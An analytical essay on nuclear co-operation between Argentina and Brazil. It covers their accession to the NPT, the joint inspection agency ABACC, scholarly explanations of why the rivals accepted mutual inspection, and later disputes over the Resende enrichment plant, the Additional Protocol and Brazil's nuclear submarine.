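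Luiz Felipe Lampreia, the foreign minister, had been a junior member of Brazil's delegation when countries negotiated the treaty in 1968. He was franker, saying in 1998 that Brazilian diplomats still considered it bad and unbalanced. But refusing to sign on principle had become a problem for Brazil's credibility. Brazil wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council and foreign technology for its space programme, and it was hard to explain why a country with no intention of building a bomb would not join.

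Opponents replied that Brazil had already given every guarantee anyone could reasonably want. Its 1988 constitution allowed only peaceful nuclear activity, the Treaty of Tlatelolco banned nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors were checking its plants. Opponents argued that by joining the NPT, Brazil would be accepting second-class status for nothing in return.

Reis da Silva and Mallmann also connect Brazil's decision with India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which made Brazil's nuclear co-operation with India embarrassing. The tests may have made Congress act faster, but Cardoso had sent it the treaty eleven months before they took place.

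Accounts of Brazil's accession give different dates because they refer to different steps:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July 1998 | Congress approved the treaty |
| 13 July 1998 | The United States announced that Brazil had joined |
| 18 September 1998 | Lampreia handed over the instrument of accession in Washington |
| 7 December 1998 | A presidential decree made the treaty part of Brazilian law |

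A state joins the NPT by depositing its instrument of accession, which Brazil did on 18 September 1998. The 13 July date probably comes from Clinton's *Statement on Brazil's Ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1998), which said Brazil had acceded that day. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Moves to Join CTBT, NPT* (1998) dates the legislature's vote to 13 July, but notes that Brazil still had to deposit the instrument. Presidência da República's *Decreto Nº 2864, de 7 de dezembro de 1998* (1998) is the better authority on both events, and gives 2 July for the vote and 18 September for the deposit.

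At the ceremony in Washington (USIS Washington File, *Albright, Lampreia Hail Brazil's Accession to NPT*, 1998), Lampreia said the treaty would not meet its goal until all existing nuclear weapons were gone. He also offered the arrangement with Argentina as an example to other countries.

### What they got in return

Argentina's gains are easier to identify than Brazil's. Reis da Silva and Mallmann report that the United States offered to withdraw from the bidding for a research reactor in Egypt if Argentina fully accepted non-proliferation, and that Argentina earned about $32.5 million from the contract. They think these contacts helped persuade Menem, who announced in December 1993 that he would seek ratification of the NPT. The deal came more than a year before Argentina joined the treaty, so it looks like a reward for the country's change of policy as a whole.

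Reis da Silva and Mallmann conclude that joining the NPT brought Brazil more losses than gains. They argue that the main barriers to technology had already fallen by 1994, once the Quadripartite Agreement and Tlatelolco were in force. This fits the American law of 1978, which required comprehensive safeguards but not NPT membership. But their article also reports that Brazil had to import uranium from 1996, and that its main suppliers, the United States and Germany, insisted on NPT membership. If so, joining had some practical value, because a supplier can ask for more than the law requires.

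Their verdict also depends on what Brazil would have kept by staying out of the treaty. Brazil had already given up the right to build a bomb. It could still leave its commitments more easily than a treaty member could, and it still had its standing as a critic of the treaty, though that standing mattered less each year as other critics joined.

### Halfway house or better terms

Argentina's government described ABACC as a step toward joining the NPT. Cardenas (1995), in *Letter dated 23 February 1995 from the Permanent Representative of Argentina*, called accession "the culmination of a process" that had begun more than a decade earlier and had included the creation of ABACC. The order of events fits this description, but the description may make the process seem more planned than it was. The 1990 Foz do Iguaçu declaration did not commit either country to joining the NPT, and Brazil joined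 three and a half years after Argentina.

On the other view, ABACC let the two countries enter the global system on better terms than they could have had alone. The legal differences from an ordinary safeguards agreement are real:

| | Ordinary agreement under the NPT | Quadripartite Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | One country and the IAEA | Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA |
| Why the country accepts safeguards | The NPT requires it | Both countries asked for them |
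| Accounts that the IAEA verifies | The country's own | ABACC's |
| Inspectors from another country's programme | None | ABACC's |
| How long it lasts | As long as the country is in the NPT | In 1991, as long as both countries kept the Bilateral Agreement |

The agreement also includes added wording to protect technological secrets and its own rules for submarine fuel. The IAEA must treat ABACC and its members at least as favourably as any comparable regional system, which in practice means Euratom. Argentina and Brazil had long complained that the rules favoured richer countries, and this clause gave them the same treatment as Western Europe.

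These better terms apply only to inspection. Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT in the same class as every other country without nuclear weapons.

ABACC was therefore only partly an alternative to the global system. It replaced IAEA inspection for about two years, and only at some plants. The two agreements of 1991 were closer to a real alternative to NPT membership, because they gave other countries the same assurance about nuclear material without requiring Argentina or Brazil to sign a treaty they considered discriminatory. They substituted for membership for eleven months in Argentina's case and four and a half years in Brazil's.

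Neither Argentina nor Brazil had to negotiate a new safeguards agreement when it joined the NPT, because the IAEA accepted the existing one in exchanges of letters, with Argentina in 1997 and with Brazil in 1999. In 1991, Brazil could have ended comprehensive IAEA inspection by leaving its Bilateral Agreement with Argentina. Under Brazil's 1999 letters, which are in the IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina* (2000), the safeguards continue as long as Brazil belongs to at least one of the Bilateral Agreement, the Treaty of Tlatelolco and the NPT, so the IAEA's inspections no longer depend on ABACC's survival.

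Brazil kept objecting to the system after joining it. In its report to the 2015 NPT review conference (United Nations, 2015), it said that nuclear weapons underpin "an unjust and discriminatory international order".

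## 1995 to 2026: scholars disagree about why the rivals let each other in

Political scientists began explaining the inspections almost as soon as they started, with accounts by Etel Solingen in 1994 and by John Redick and Mitchell Reiss in 1995, the year Argentina joined the NPT. They and later scholars disagree mainly about how much the two countries had feared each other. If mutual inspection defused a dangerous nuclear rivalry, other dangerous rivals might try it, but its success is much weaker evidence for them if Argentina and Brazil were never very afraid of each other's bomb.

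### Insurance against the other's bomb

João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, whose work Spektor summarises, think the two countries really feared each other. They see a security dilemma, in which one country's precautions alarm the other into taking its own. Resende-Santos wrote in 2002 that each country developed nuclear technology "as an insurance policy against the other's nuclear ambitions". In 2010, Kupchan stressed Argentina's decline. By 1983 it had lost a war, its economy was shrinking and its military regime's atrocities had isolated it abroad. It could no longer expect to keep up with Brazil, so it tried to bind Brazil with agreements while it still could.

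There is some good evidence that the two countries feared each other. Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) quotes a warning in a US intelligence estimate of September 1982 that if one country built a nuclear device, the other might hurry to get a weapon. According to Stuenkel's *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry*, Brazil's president-elect, Tancredo Neves, asked at a 1985 briefing whether the country was ready to react to an Argentine nuclear attack. An Argentine speaker told the 2012 Rio conference that Argentina had kept three border provinces underdeveloped so that they would be a no man's land if Brazil invaded. Because that precaution was expensive, it is stronger evidence of fear than a general's request for a bigger budget.

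But an invasion is different from a nuclear attack, and Spektor found that Brazil's leaders did not think Argentina's nuclear progress threatening enough to need a specific response. Mallea and colleagues treat Brazil's faster enrichment work after 1983 as technological competition that never extended to security. That distinction is a little too neat, because a government that wanted insurance against an Argentine bomb would also have sped up enrichment.

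The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because Argentina formally asked for mutual safeguards in 1985, after its fear of Brazil had fallen. During the Falklands War of 1982, Brazil took over Argentina's consular work in Britain and made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast, according to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the proposals that led to ABACC. By 1984, Spektor reports, Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy.

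Kupchan's version also depends on Brazil having been clearly the stronger country. Brazil had the larger economy, but it was behind Argentina in enrichment until 1987, its foreign debt was growing rapidly and its generals were losing power. Stuenkel notes that each country thought the other was militarily superior.

Some of the insurance motive outlasted the rivalry. Spektor cites a leaked American cable from 2009 in which Argentine officials said that if Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons, Argentina would respond with an advanced peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker, to show what it could do.

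### What the cables and the witnesses changed

Former negotiators had met scholars to discuss this history in 1989, 1996, 1998 and 2008, but the Rio conference was the first where they had the diplomatic cables in front of them. Using a method called critical oral history, the organisers interviewed the participants in advance, gave them about 200 pages of documents and then questioned them together for three days. Witnesses therefore had to reconcile their memories with the telegrams and with the recollections of their former counterparts. The organisers also asked what would have happened if a government had acted differently, and avoided inviting anyone so eminent that the others would defer to them.

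The conference's main finding, that the rivalry never became a nuclear one, rests partly on witnesses who had a motive to say so. Mallea and colleagues explain that both foreign ministries use the success of the co-operation to fend off further outside controls. An account in which nobody was ever afraid helps them do that. All four Brazilian witnesses were also career diplomats, and nobody spoke for Brazil's armed forces or its nuclear commission, where fear of Argentina or interest in a bomb would have been strongest.

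The cables are better evidence, since the officials who wrote them had no success story to protect. They show four attempts to draft a nuclear agreement between 1967 and 1979. Mallea and colleagues attribute three of these to Brazil, so it was not always the reluctant partner. In 1974 Brazil's foreign minister set out the benefits of nuclear co-operation in a memorandum, and President Geisel wrote on it by hand that this would be possible only after the two countries had resolved their pending issues, including the Itaipu dam. This supports Mallea's view that the dam was the obstacle, although the head of Nuclebrás left it off a list of obstacles two years later.

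However, not all the documents point to low fear. Mallea and colleagues acknowledge that both countries' intelligence services reported at the time that a nuclear spiral was a real possibility. But the new evidence shows fairly well that the presidents and diplomats who made nuclear policy did not act on those warnings.

The reasons they stayed calm are less clear. Neither country could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and Mallea and colleagues leave open how Brazil would have reacted if Argentina had been able to. Januário (2024), in *Decisión política, no problema técnico*, puts more weight on choice, treating the danger of dual-use technology as a political decision rather than a technical problem. Technical limits and political choice probably both mattered. Brazil's government had the reassuring estimate of Pilcaniyeu's electricity supply and chose to believe it.

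### A shared grievance

Redick, Reiss, Wrobel and James Doyle argue that hostility to outside controls brought the two countries together. Doyle's *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (1999), which reports on a workshop with former officials, describes the two countries' security concerns about each other as "never overriding". Each also gained directly from the other's refusal to sign the NPT, because neither had to face criticism alone.

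Mallea makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that Argentina and Brazil formed a common "nuclear identity" while opposing the NPT in the 1960s and 1970s, and that ABACC grew out of it. The two countries had already agreed in the 1950s to take turns on the IAEA's board, and they kept to this almost without a break. Gabriel and Pacheco (2025), in *Towards a South American theory of nuclear development*, likewise argue that theories centred on weapons are wrong about both programmes, and that the two countries were pursuing economic development and autonomy. This fits most of what they built, but it fits less well with the Brazilian ministers who wanted to keep a weapons option in 1967, or with the air force's shafts at Cachimbo.

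A shared grievance explains why Argentina and Brazil would support each other, but not why they would inspect each other. Their 1980 agreement gave them a united front without inspections, and they could have stopped there. If neither much feared the other, they had little need to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

Argentina and Brazil most likely let each other in because they needed to convince other countries. Argentina's foreign ministry had liked Findley's plan for mutual inspection partly because it might ease a dispute over safeguards with Canada, one of Argentina's main nuclear suppliers. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* also describes an earlier plan. In 1974, West German diplomats hoping to sell reactors to Brazil suggested a South American inspectorate called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom and with Argentina and Brazil as its first members, but Brazil was not persuaded.

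Both plans came from outside South America. A grievance dating from the 1960s cannot explain why support for inspection grew within Argentina and Brazil mainly in the 1980s, especially after civilian rule returned.

### Civilian control, debt and open markets

Solingen attributed the inspections to domestic politics, particularly economic opening. A government that wants foreign investment has a reason to give up nuclear secrecy, which costs money and frightens away lenders and suppliers. Menem and Collor, who agreed to the inspections in 1990, had both won elections on promises to control inflation. Spektor, drawing on Solingen, reports that Menem even considered privatising a large part of Argentina's nuclear programme.

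Some former officials at Doyle's workshop thought later events had proved this view right. Trade between the two countries grew from about $1 billion in 1985 to nearly $15 billion in 1998. But the governments also signed a major trade agreement in 1986 and later created a common market, Mercosur, so the growth is very weak evidence of the effect of nuclear policy.

Military governments settled the dam dispute and signed the first nuclear agreement, so the simpler claim that democracy caused the co-operation does not fit the chronology. Civilian presidents opened the enrichment plants, and generals might not have. But Alfonsín and Sarney were both civilians, and only Alfonsín, who faced much weaker armed forces, wanted inspections in 1985. The deciding factor seems to have been whether a civilian government could overrule the people who ran the secret plants.

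### Experts and presidents

Sara Kutchesfahani, writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 2012, gives much of the credit to scientists and officials who had known one another for years. They worked out in the joint working group how mutual inspection could operate, and Menem and Collor then adopted their proposals.

This explains well why ABACC could start so quickly, but not why the presidents wanted it. Experts can have a design ready, but the government has to decide to use it. Engineers had been visiting each other's laboratories since 1967, but the visits had not led to any inspections, and the head of Brazil's nuclear commission had advised Sarney against opening the enrichment plant.

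Nicholas Wheeler, who helped organise the Rio conference, was interested in trust between leaders. Rubens Ricupero, Sarney's adviser, told the conference that Sarney's friendship for Alfonsín was sincere. Witnesses also thought that Neves was more suspicious of Argentina than Sarney and might have moved more slowly if he had lived. That guess is doubtful because, according to Doyle's report, Neves met Alfonsín in February 1985 and promised to work towards mutual inspection, and Sarney then failed to support the idea.

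Trust between Presidents Alfonsín and Sarney also had limits. They had no common language and were in touch only occasionally. Soares, Januário and Valdivieso (2020) argue in *La cooperación nuclear argentino-brasileña* that Brazilian reluctance kept the partnership from going further, which would be surprising if trust had driven it. Both presidents had also left office before the two countries agreed to the inspections. Their friendship may have kept the talks alive through the Cachimbo affair, but ABACC was useful because it did not depend on who was president. Mallea and colleagues themselves describe the inspections as protection against future leaders who might choose a different course.

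### American pressure

Argentina and Brazil were resisting the United States, but they also came to want its goodwill. Most participants at Doyle's workshop thought the United States had only limited direct influence. Former Argentine and Brazilian officials would naturally prefer to say that their governments had not given in to pressure, but some details support them.

American export controls slowed both programmes and made them more expensive. In the early to mid-1980s, for example, American diplomats stopped other countries from supplying key parts for Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza. But the controls also hardened resistance, and some participants thought they had made the two countries less likely to join the system. Carter's administration dismissed Findley's plan, although American diplomats later supported it.

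Pressure seems to have worked better once no supplier offered easier terms. In the 1970s Brazil could turn from the United States to West Germany for nuclear technology. In the late 1980s Germany, France and Britain began to require IAEA safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants, as the United States and Canada already did. The United States was also offering more by then, including access to supercomputers and satellite technology in exchange for further commitments.

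This helps explain why the two governments went beyond ABACC. Several participants recalled that a 1989 conference in Montevideo helped convince Argentine and Brazilian officials that a purely bilateral system would not end the export controls. American laboratories had also trained many of the experts who would run the inspections, and officials credited this training with letting ABACC start work within about six months.

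### What other rivals would need

Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, asks whether other countries could import the system. The answer depends on which of these causes did the work in South America:

| If the main cause was | Good prospects for mutual inspection | Poor prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the other's bomb | Both could build one, and the side losing ground wants to bind the other | One side expects to win the race |
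| Shared grievance | Both face the same outside controls and have little fear of each other | Outside powers exempt or protect one of them |
| Civilian control and economic opening | Both governments need trade and credit, and can overrule the people who run the programme | The armed forces control the programme, or the economy is closed |
| Expert ties and trust between leaders | Engineers have worked together for years, and a leader will open a plant first | The two sides have no regular contact |

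Most of the favourable conditions were present together by 1990, so it is hard to tell from the final agreement which of them were necessary. Brazil's refusal in 1985 is more informative, because the shared grievance, the contacts between engineers and the American export controls were already in place then.

Three things had changed by 1990. Brazil had a president who was willing to confront the armed forces and wanted to open the economy. The main nuclear suppliers were coordinating more closely. And Brazil had learned to enrich uranium, so an agreement would no longer keep it behind Argentina. The grievance probably made the two countries willing to work together, but these later changes look more important to Brazil's decision to let inspectors in. They suggest that a country that expects to catch up with its neighbour will put off inspection until it has, even if it likes and trusts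 that neighbour.

Mallea and colleagues contrast Argentina and Brazil with India and Pakistan, and do not claim that their findings apply to countries that are enemies as well as rivals. If fear was the main reason Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections, enemies have the most to gain from inspecting each other. But if the inspections depended on an absence of fear, enemies are the least likely to agree to them, because each would suspect the other's inspectors of choosing targets to attack.

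## 2004 to 2026: how far the joint agency has stood in for global rules

Brazil and Argentina had accepted every inspection the NPT required by the time Brazil joined the treaty in 1998. Other governments then began asking for more, and Brazil in particular often replied that ABACC was enough.

### Covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2000 Brazil's state nuclear fuel company hired the navy to build a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro, using the navy's own centrifuges. The plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, for the power reactors at Angra. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes a first module of four cascades, which are groups of centrifuges piped together so that each stage enriches the gas a little further.

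When IAEA inspectors visited in April 2004, walls and coverings hid some of the equipment, according to NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*. Brazil said it was protecting a valuable centrifuge design, which had two magnetic bearings where others had one. The timing was bad because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had recently admitted supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, a 2004 article in *Science*, warned that the outcome at Resende would set a precedent for Iran.

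The IAEA wanted to see the machines because an enrichment plant's accounts can balance even while it makes undeclared material. Suppose a plant declares that it fed in 900 kg of natural uranium and took out 100 kg enriched to 4 per cent, along with 800 kg of waste at 0.3 per cent. The uranium-235 going in should equal the uranium-235 coming out, and it does:

900 × 0.711% ≈ 6.4 kg

(100 × 4%) + (800 × 0.3%) = 6.4 kg.

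If the operator also fed in undeclared uranium and drew off the product through a spare valve, these figures would stay the same, and an inspector could weigh every declared cylinder and find nothing wrong. The operator could also send enriched uranium through the cascades again to enrich it further. Most of the work in enrichment comes early. By the standard formula, with waste at 0.3 per cent, uranium at 5 per cent has already had about 70 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

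Inspectors therefore check the pipes for places to feed or withdraw gas that are missing from the plant's drawings, and for connections that would let one cascade feed another. An operator can show them most of this without revealing how a bearing works, so the two sides could compromise, although a screen big enough to hide a bearing might also hide a valve.

Short-notice visits were another problem. At centrifuge plants elsewhere, the IAEA relied on getting inspectors into the cascade hall soon after they arrived. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would be too short to cover the sensitive parts each time, which is presumably why it wanted permanent screens.

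In October three IAEA inspectors went back. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that they had accepted Brazil's restrictions for the day to find out whether they could still do their job. This time Brazil showed them pipes and valves but kept other centrifuge parts covered. On 25 November the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

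Inspectors call this kind of arrangement managed access, meaning that they confirm a plant follows the rules without seeing certain agreed secrets. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the first module but had to redesign the casings for later ones. The IAEA also planned extra seals and surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

IAEA officials were reportedly confident that this would work. The arrangement is sensible for known entry and exit points, but it gives less protection against a hidden one, which was why the IAEA wanted to see the machines. Some observers suspected that the covers hid the origin of the design, because of persistent rumours that Brazil had copied a German or Pakistani centrifuge. That would have been embarrassing, but it would not have meant that Brazil was diverting uranium. Others estimated that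 Resende, if reconfigured, could produce enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year. Brazil vigorously denied this, and nobody produced evidence that it meant to reconfigure the plant.

Brazil's foreign ministry said in early April 2004 that ABACC had already accepted the proposed procedures, while the IAEA was still negotiating over them (Agência Brasil, *Foreign ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states*, 2004). Brazil therefore had ABACC's approval more than seven months before it had the IAEA's.

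ABACC's Argentine inspectors had been checking the navy's enrichment work at Iperó for a decade, so they may have had good reason to think they could manage with less access. Or ABACC may have been more accommodating because Brazil was one of its two owners. The ministry gave no reasons, and it had an interest in making the IAEA look unreasonable. Even with ABACC's approval, Brazil waited for the IAEA's agreement before declaring the plant ready for uranium gas. Governments worried about Iran would have been unlikely to accept a precedent approved only by an agency that Brazil half owned.

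### The Additional Protocol and the suppliers' exception

The Additional Protocol is meant for places that inspectors don't know about, unlike the plant at Resende. A country that accepts it must tell the IAEA about activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as research on enrichment or the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activity, it can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can normally conclude this only about the material the country has declared.

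Brazil has no Additional Protocol in force, and Ban Monitor, which tracks support for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, recommends that it conclude one. Argentina is not known to have one in force either. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) cited the IAEA's consistent finding that nobody had diverted "declared nuclear material". That finding is useful, but it covers only the material Brazil has declared.

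ABACC cannot close this gap. Its Common System applies only once nuclear material is involved, so it does not cover a workshop that builds centrifuges and tests them without uranium. Even if the workshop began using undeclared uranium, ABACC's inspectors would need a reason to look there. Nuclear engineers in the two countries know each other, which might help, but those contacts did not alert Argentina to Brazil's uranium deal with China at the time.

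The IAEA can also get information about Brazil from other countries that have accepted the protocol. In March 2024, press reports said France would keep helping Brazil with its nuclear-powered submarine. The IAEA's *Propulsion nucléaire navale* (2024) says the agency wrote to France that May to ask for any relevant information that France had to report under its own protocol. France replied in October that its help, which began in 2008, was for the submarine's conventional parts. ABACC has no comparable right to question Brazil's suppliers.

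Brazil argues that the NPT requires only comprehensive safeguards, that the protocol is voluntary, and that nobody may make it a condition for using rights under the treaty. It also considers it unfair to impose new duties on countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers fail to disarm. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil joined the NPT on the assumption that it would not have to accept more safeguards than it already had. They sympathise with Brazil, writing that the North made the game and "cannot change the rules after the South finally decides to play".

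This is a fair complaint about the bargain, but it does not answer the technical point. A Brazilian diplomat argued in 2004 that an open democracy with a good record did not need the wider inspections. Every government with a good record could make the same argument, which would leave the IAEA with wider access only in countries that everyone already distrusted. Brazil would also have found it unacceptable to be counted among those countries.

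The strongest pressure came through trade. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of exporting countries, sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that already had working plants. This would have divided countries without nuclear weapons into those trusted with the technology and those not. Argentine officials said they would block such a rule. Argentina and Brazil could each do so because both had joined the group in the 1990s and it decides by consensus.

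The group turned instead to a list of conditions for the buyer. The obvious ones were membership of the NPT and comprehensive safeguards. Many members also wanted to require an Additional Protocol, but Argentina and Brazil refused. The group compromised in its June 2011 guidelines, which say that a buyer should have comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", be applying suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, "including a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials". The text does not name ABACC, but in effect the alternative applied only to ABACC's members, because the other regional system, Euratom, covers countries that already had the protocol.

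ABACC comes closer here than anywhere else to standing in for a global rule, though the exception covers only enrichment and reprocessing technology, which suppliers rarely sell to anyone. The guidelines already allowed exports of ordinary reactors and fuel without the protocol. The word "pending" implies that the arrangement is temporary, but the guidelines set no deadline, and Brazil has gone 15 years without acting on the protocol. Neither country is known to have bought an enrichment or reprocessing plant under the exception, so it has mainly helped them avoid a formal second-class status so far.

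The substitution is also hard to defend on technical grounds. A regional accounting system checks declared material, as comprehensive safeguards already do, while the protocol was designed to find what states do not declare. Argentina and Brazil won the exception because they had votes in the group and an institution that other members could cite to justify it. India was outside the NPT and had no vote in the group. It objected to the same revision because the NPT condition excluded it, but it got no exception.

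Other countries may now find ways around the protocol. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, called the inspection terms of a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal very satisfactory, although they do not include the protocol. According to Petronotícias' *Agência atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita*, inspectors could enter with two hours' notice, but only at nuclear facilities. Brazil can reasonably ask why it should accept more inspection than Saudi Arabia. The deal also suggests that a powerful supplier's consent can substitute for the protocol, as ABACC did for Argentina and Brazil in 2011.

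### Article 13 and the submarine

Brazil's navy has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since the 1970s. The Bilateral Agreement suspends ABACC's normal inspections of material used for propulsion, and Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement covers what the IAEA may do during that suspension.

The article requires the country to notify the IAEA, through ABACC, that it plans to use safeguarded material to power a vehicle. The country must also declare that this breaks no earlier safeguards commitment and that the material will not go into explosives in the meantime. The country and the IAEA then make an arrangement on "special procedures", which apply only while the material is in use for propulsion, in a submarine or in a prototype on land. During that time the IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material. Normal safeguards resume when the material moves to any other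 nuclear activity.

The standard NPT safeguards agreement has a similar clause, but its wording is that safeguards do not apply to the material. Article 13 replaces them with special procedures, which Brazil presents as a continuing form of safeguards. This wording is slightly more favourable to the inspectors. Under the article, the arrangement can cover matters such as timing and reporting, but it cannot require Brazil to get approval for the submarine or reveal classified knowledge about it.

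The IAEA therefore has to vouch for fuel that it may never examine closely. The fuel stays inside the reactor for years, and the submarine may be at sea for months. Inspectors could measure the fuel before it goes in and after it comes out, but detailed measurements would reveal its design, which navies keep secret because it affects the submarine's performance. A missing fuel element might also go unnoticed until the next refuelling.

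Brazil says the submarine will carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium. Low-enriched fuel poses less risk than the weapons-grade fuel in American and British submarines, but how much less depends on the exact enrichment. By the same formula as before, enriching uranium to just below the 20 per cent limit takes about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent enrichment.

The talks have moved slowly. This record comes from the IAEA's 2024 report and from the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2023):

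| Date | Step | ABACC's part |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Brazil told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss special procedures | None reported |
| May 2022 | Brazil proposed procedures and the first meeting took place | Attended |
| October 2022 | The IAEA visited the plants involved | Joined the meeting and the visits |
| November 2022 | The IAEA presented its own outline of possible safeguards | Attended |
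| May 2023 | The IAEA sent a reminder that Brazil had to supply design information early, and Brazil sent some | Received the reminder and passed on the information |
| September 2024 | Brazil updated the design of its land-based prototype reactor, and inspectors tested a way of checking the building without seeing secrets | Helped develop the method and carried out the check with the IAEA |

The IAEA and ABACC are already checking the prototype while Brazil builds it, which is useful because some parts will be impossible to inspect later. ABACC has taken part in the talks, carried information and helped with inspections, but it does not decide what is enough. Brazil has to agree on the arrangement with the IAEA, whose director general will then send it to the IAEA's board for "appropriate action". Member states disagree about how much say the board should have.

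In May 2026, Brazil described the consultations as regular and continuing since 2022, and the submarine was again on the board's agenda on 18 November 2026, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The two sides do not appear to have finished. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reports that the submarine is 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. But Article 13 also covers prototypes, so Brazil will need an arrangement before it can run the land-based reactor under special procedures.

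Brazil may also find it hard to keep the submarine separate from the Additional Protocol. Diplomats in Vienna told *Folha de São Paulo* that the IAEA would almost certainly need something like an additional protocol to guarantee inspection of the plants that handle the submarine's fuel and reactor, according to The Rio Times. Their argument makes sense, because inspectors who lose sight of some enriched uranium for years have more reason to want assurance that there is no secret plant that could process it. Brazil would then be under pressure to give up, for the sake of its submarine, the position it defended successfully in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

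The submarine also puts Brazil on the other side of the argument about discrimination. The five nuclear-weapon states fuel their submarines without any international inspection, so Brazil can fairly say that it accepts more oversight than they do. But most countries without nuclear weapons have no naval reactors and keep all their nuclear material under normal safeguards. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues that exempting naval fuel from full safeguards creates a two-tier system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) adds that a new class of countries with nuclear submarines would blur the NPT's line between nuclear-weapon states and the rest. It also says that how strongly the nuclear powers object depends on which country is acquiring the submarines.

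Other countries without nuclear weapons are also pursuing nuclear-powered submarines. Australia plans to acquire them with American and British help, and South Korea told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin consultations about its own programme, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). UNIDIR's *Strengthening NPT Safeguards Regime Naval Nuclear Propulsion Development* (2025) explains that Indonesia organised a meeting about such programmes in July 2024 because governments disagreed so much about them. Australia wants the IAEA's staff to work out the technical terms in confidence with each country. It opposes any "parallel processes" that would expose those talks to political influence, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear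 Propulsion*.

Both Australia and South Korea have Additional Protocols in force. If they reach arrangements before Brazil does, the IAEA's board could come to treat the protocol as a normal condition for a naval reactor. Brazil would then have to argue that ABACC makes up for its lack of a protocol. That would be hard to argue, because ABACC's own treaty suspends its normal inspections of submarine fuel.

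### More material, the same staff and a withdrawn request

ABACC's routine workload has grown. The stocks of nuclear material it checks have increased several-fold since the 1990s, including 13 per cent between the end of 2021 and 2025, with no increase in officers. Almost all the plutonium is in spent fuel, which inspectors can monitor with seals and cameras once it is in storage, so the growth is less alarming than it sounds. New enrichment cascades and large transfers of spent fuel take more of their time, and Brazil has been installing more cascades and making more of these transfers.

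The two governments have also tried to raise the agency's standing. ABACC became an observer at the IAEA in 2011, a status that Euratom was the only such body to have held before. In August 2025 the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations asked for the same status at the General Assembly. *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item* (Tropepi and Danese, 2025) noted that Euratom had been an observer there since 2011 and cited a 2021 resolution, adopted by consensus, in which the Assembly called ABACC an effective way of building confidence. Observer status would have put ABACC formally on a level with Euratom but given it no new inspection powers.

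Brazil presented the request to the Assembly's legal committee in October. In *Status de Observador para la Agencia Brasileño-Argentina de Contabilidad y Control* (2025), Brazil asked the committee to adopt the resolution by consensus. Only Cabo Verde, Honduras and Timor-Leste had joined as additional sponsors. On 21 November Brazil announced that the sponsors would not pursue the request at that session but might present it again. The committee closed the item without voting, and ABACC did not become an observer.

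The public record gives no reason for the decision. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 80th session* lists the United States as the only other country to speak about ABACC's request, after which Brazil used its right of reply. That suggests an American objection, but the United States spoke on all six observer requests the committee took up that day, including one for a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, so its concern may have been with observers in general. Brazil withdrew a request for the International Tropical Timber Organization at the same time, even though that request had many more sponsors, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom.

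The committee put off the other four requests until 2026. The provisional agenda in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session* lists them but not ABACC's request.

Political relations between the two countries have been worse than at any time since ABACC began. Javier Milei, Argentina's president since December 2023, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who returned to office in Brazil in January 2023, have insulted each other in public and disagree about relations with the United States. ABACC was supposed to keep working when the two presidents did not get on, and so far there is little sign that the dispute has affected its inspections. The two countries' ambassadors signed the 2025 request together, Brazil spoke for both countries in the committee, and Argentina was training new inspectors in October 2026.

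Shortages of money and staff are more likely to cause trouble. Milei's government has squeezed the budget of the CNEA, Argentina's atomic energy commission, and planned to sell a minority stake in Nucleoeléctrica, the company that runs the country's power reactors. The reactors would remain subject to ABACC inspection under a new owner, because the Bilateral Agreement covers all nuclear material under Argentina's jurisdiction. But Argentina pays half of ABACC's budget, and losing experienced people from its nuclear sector would weaken the checks on Brazil.

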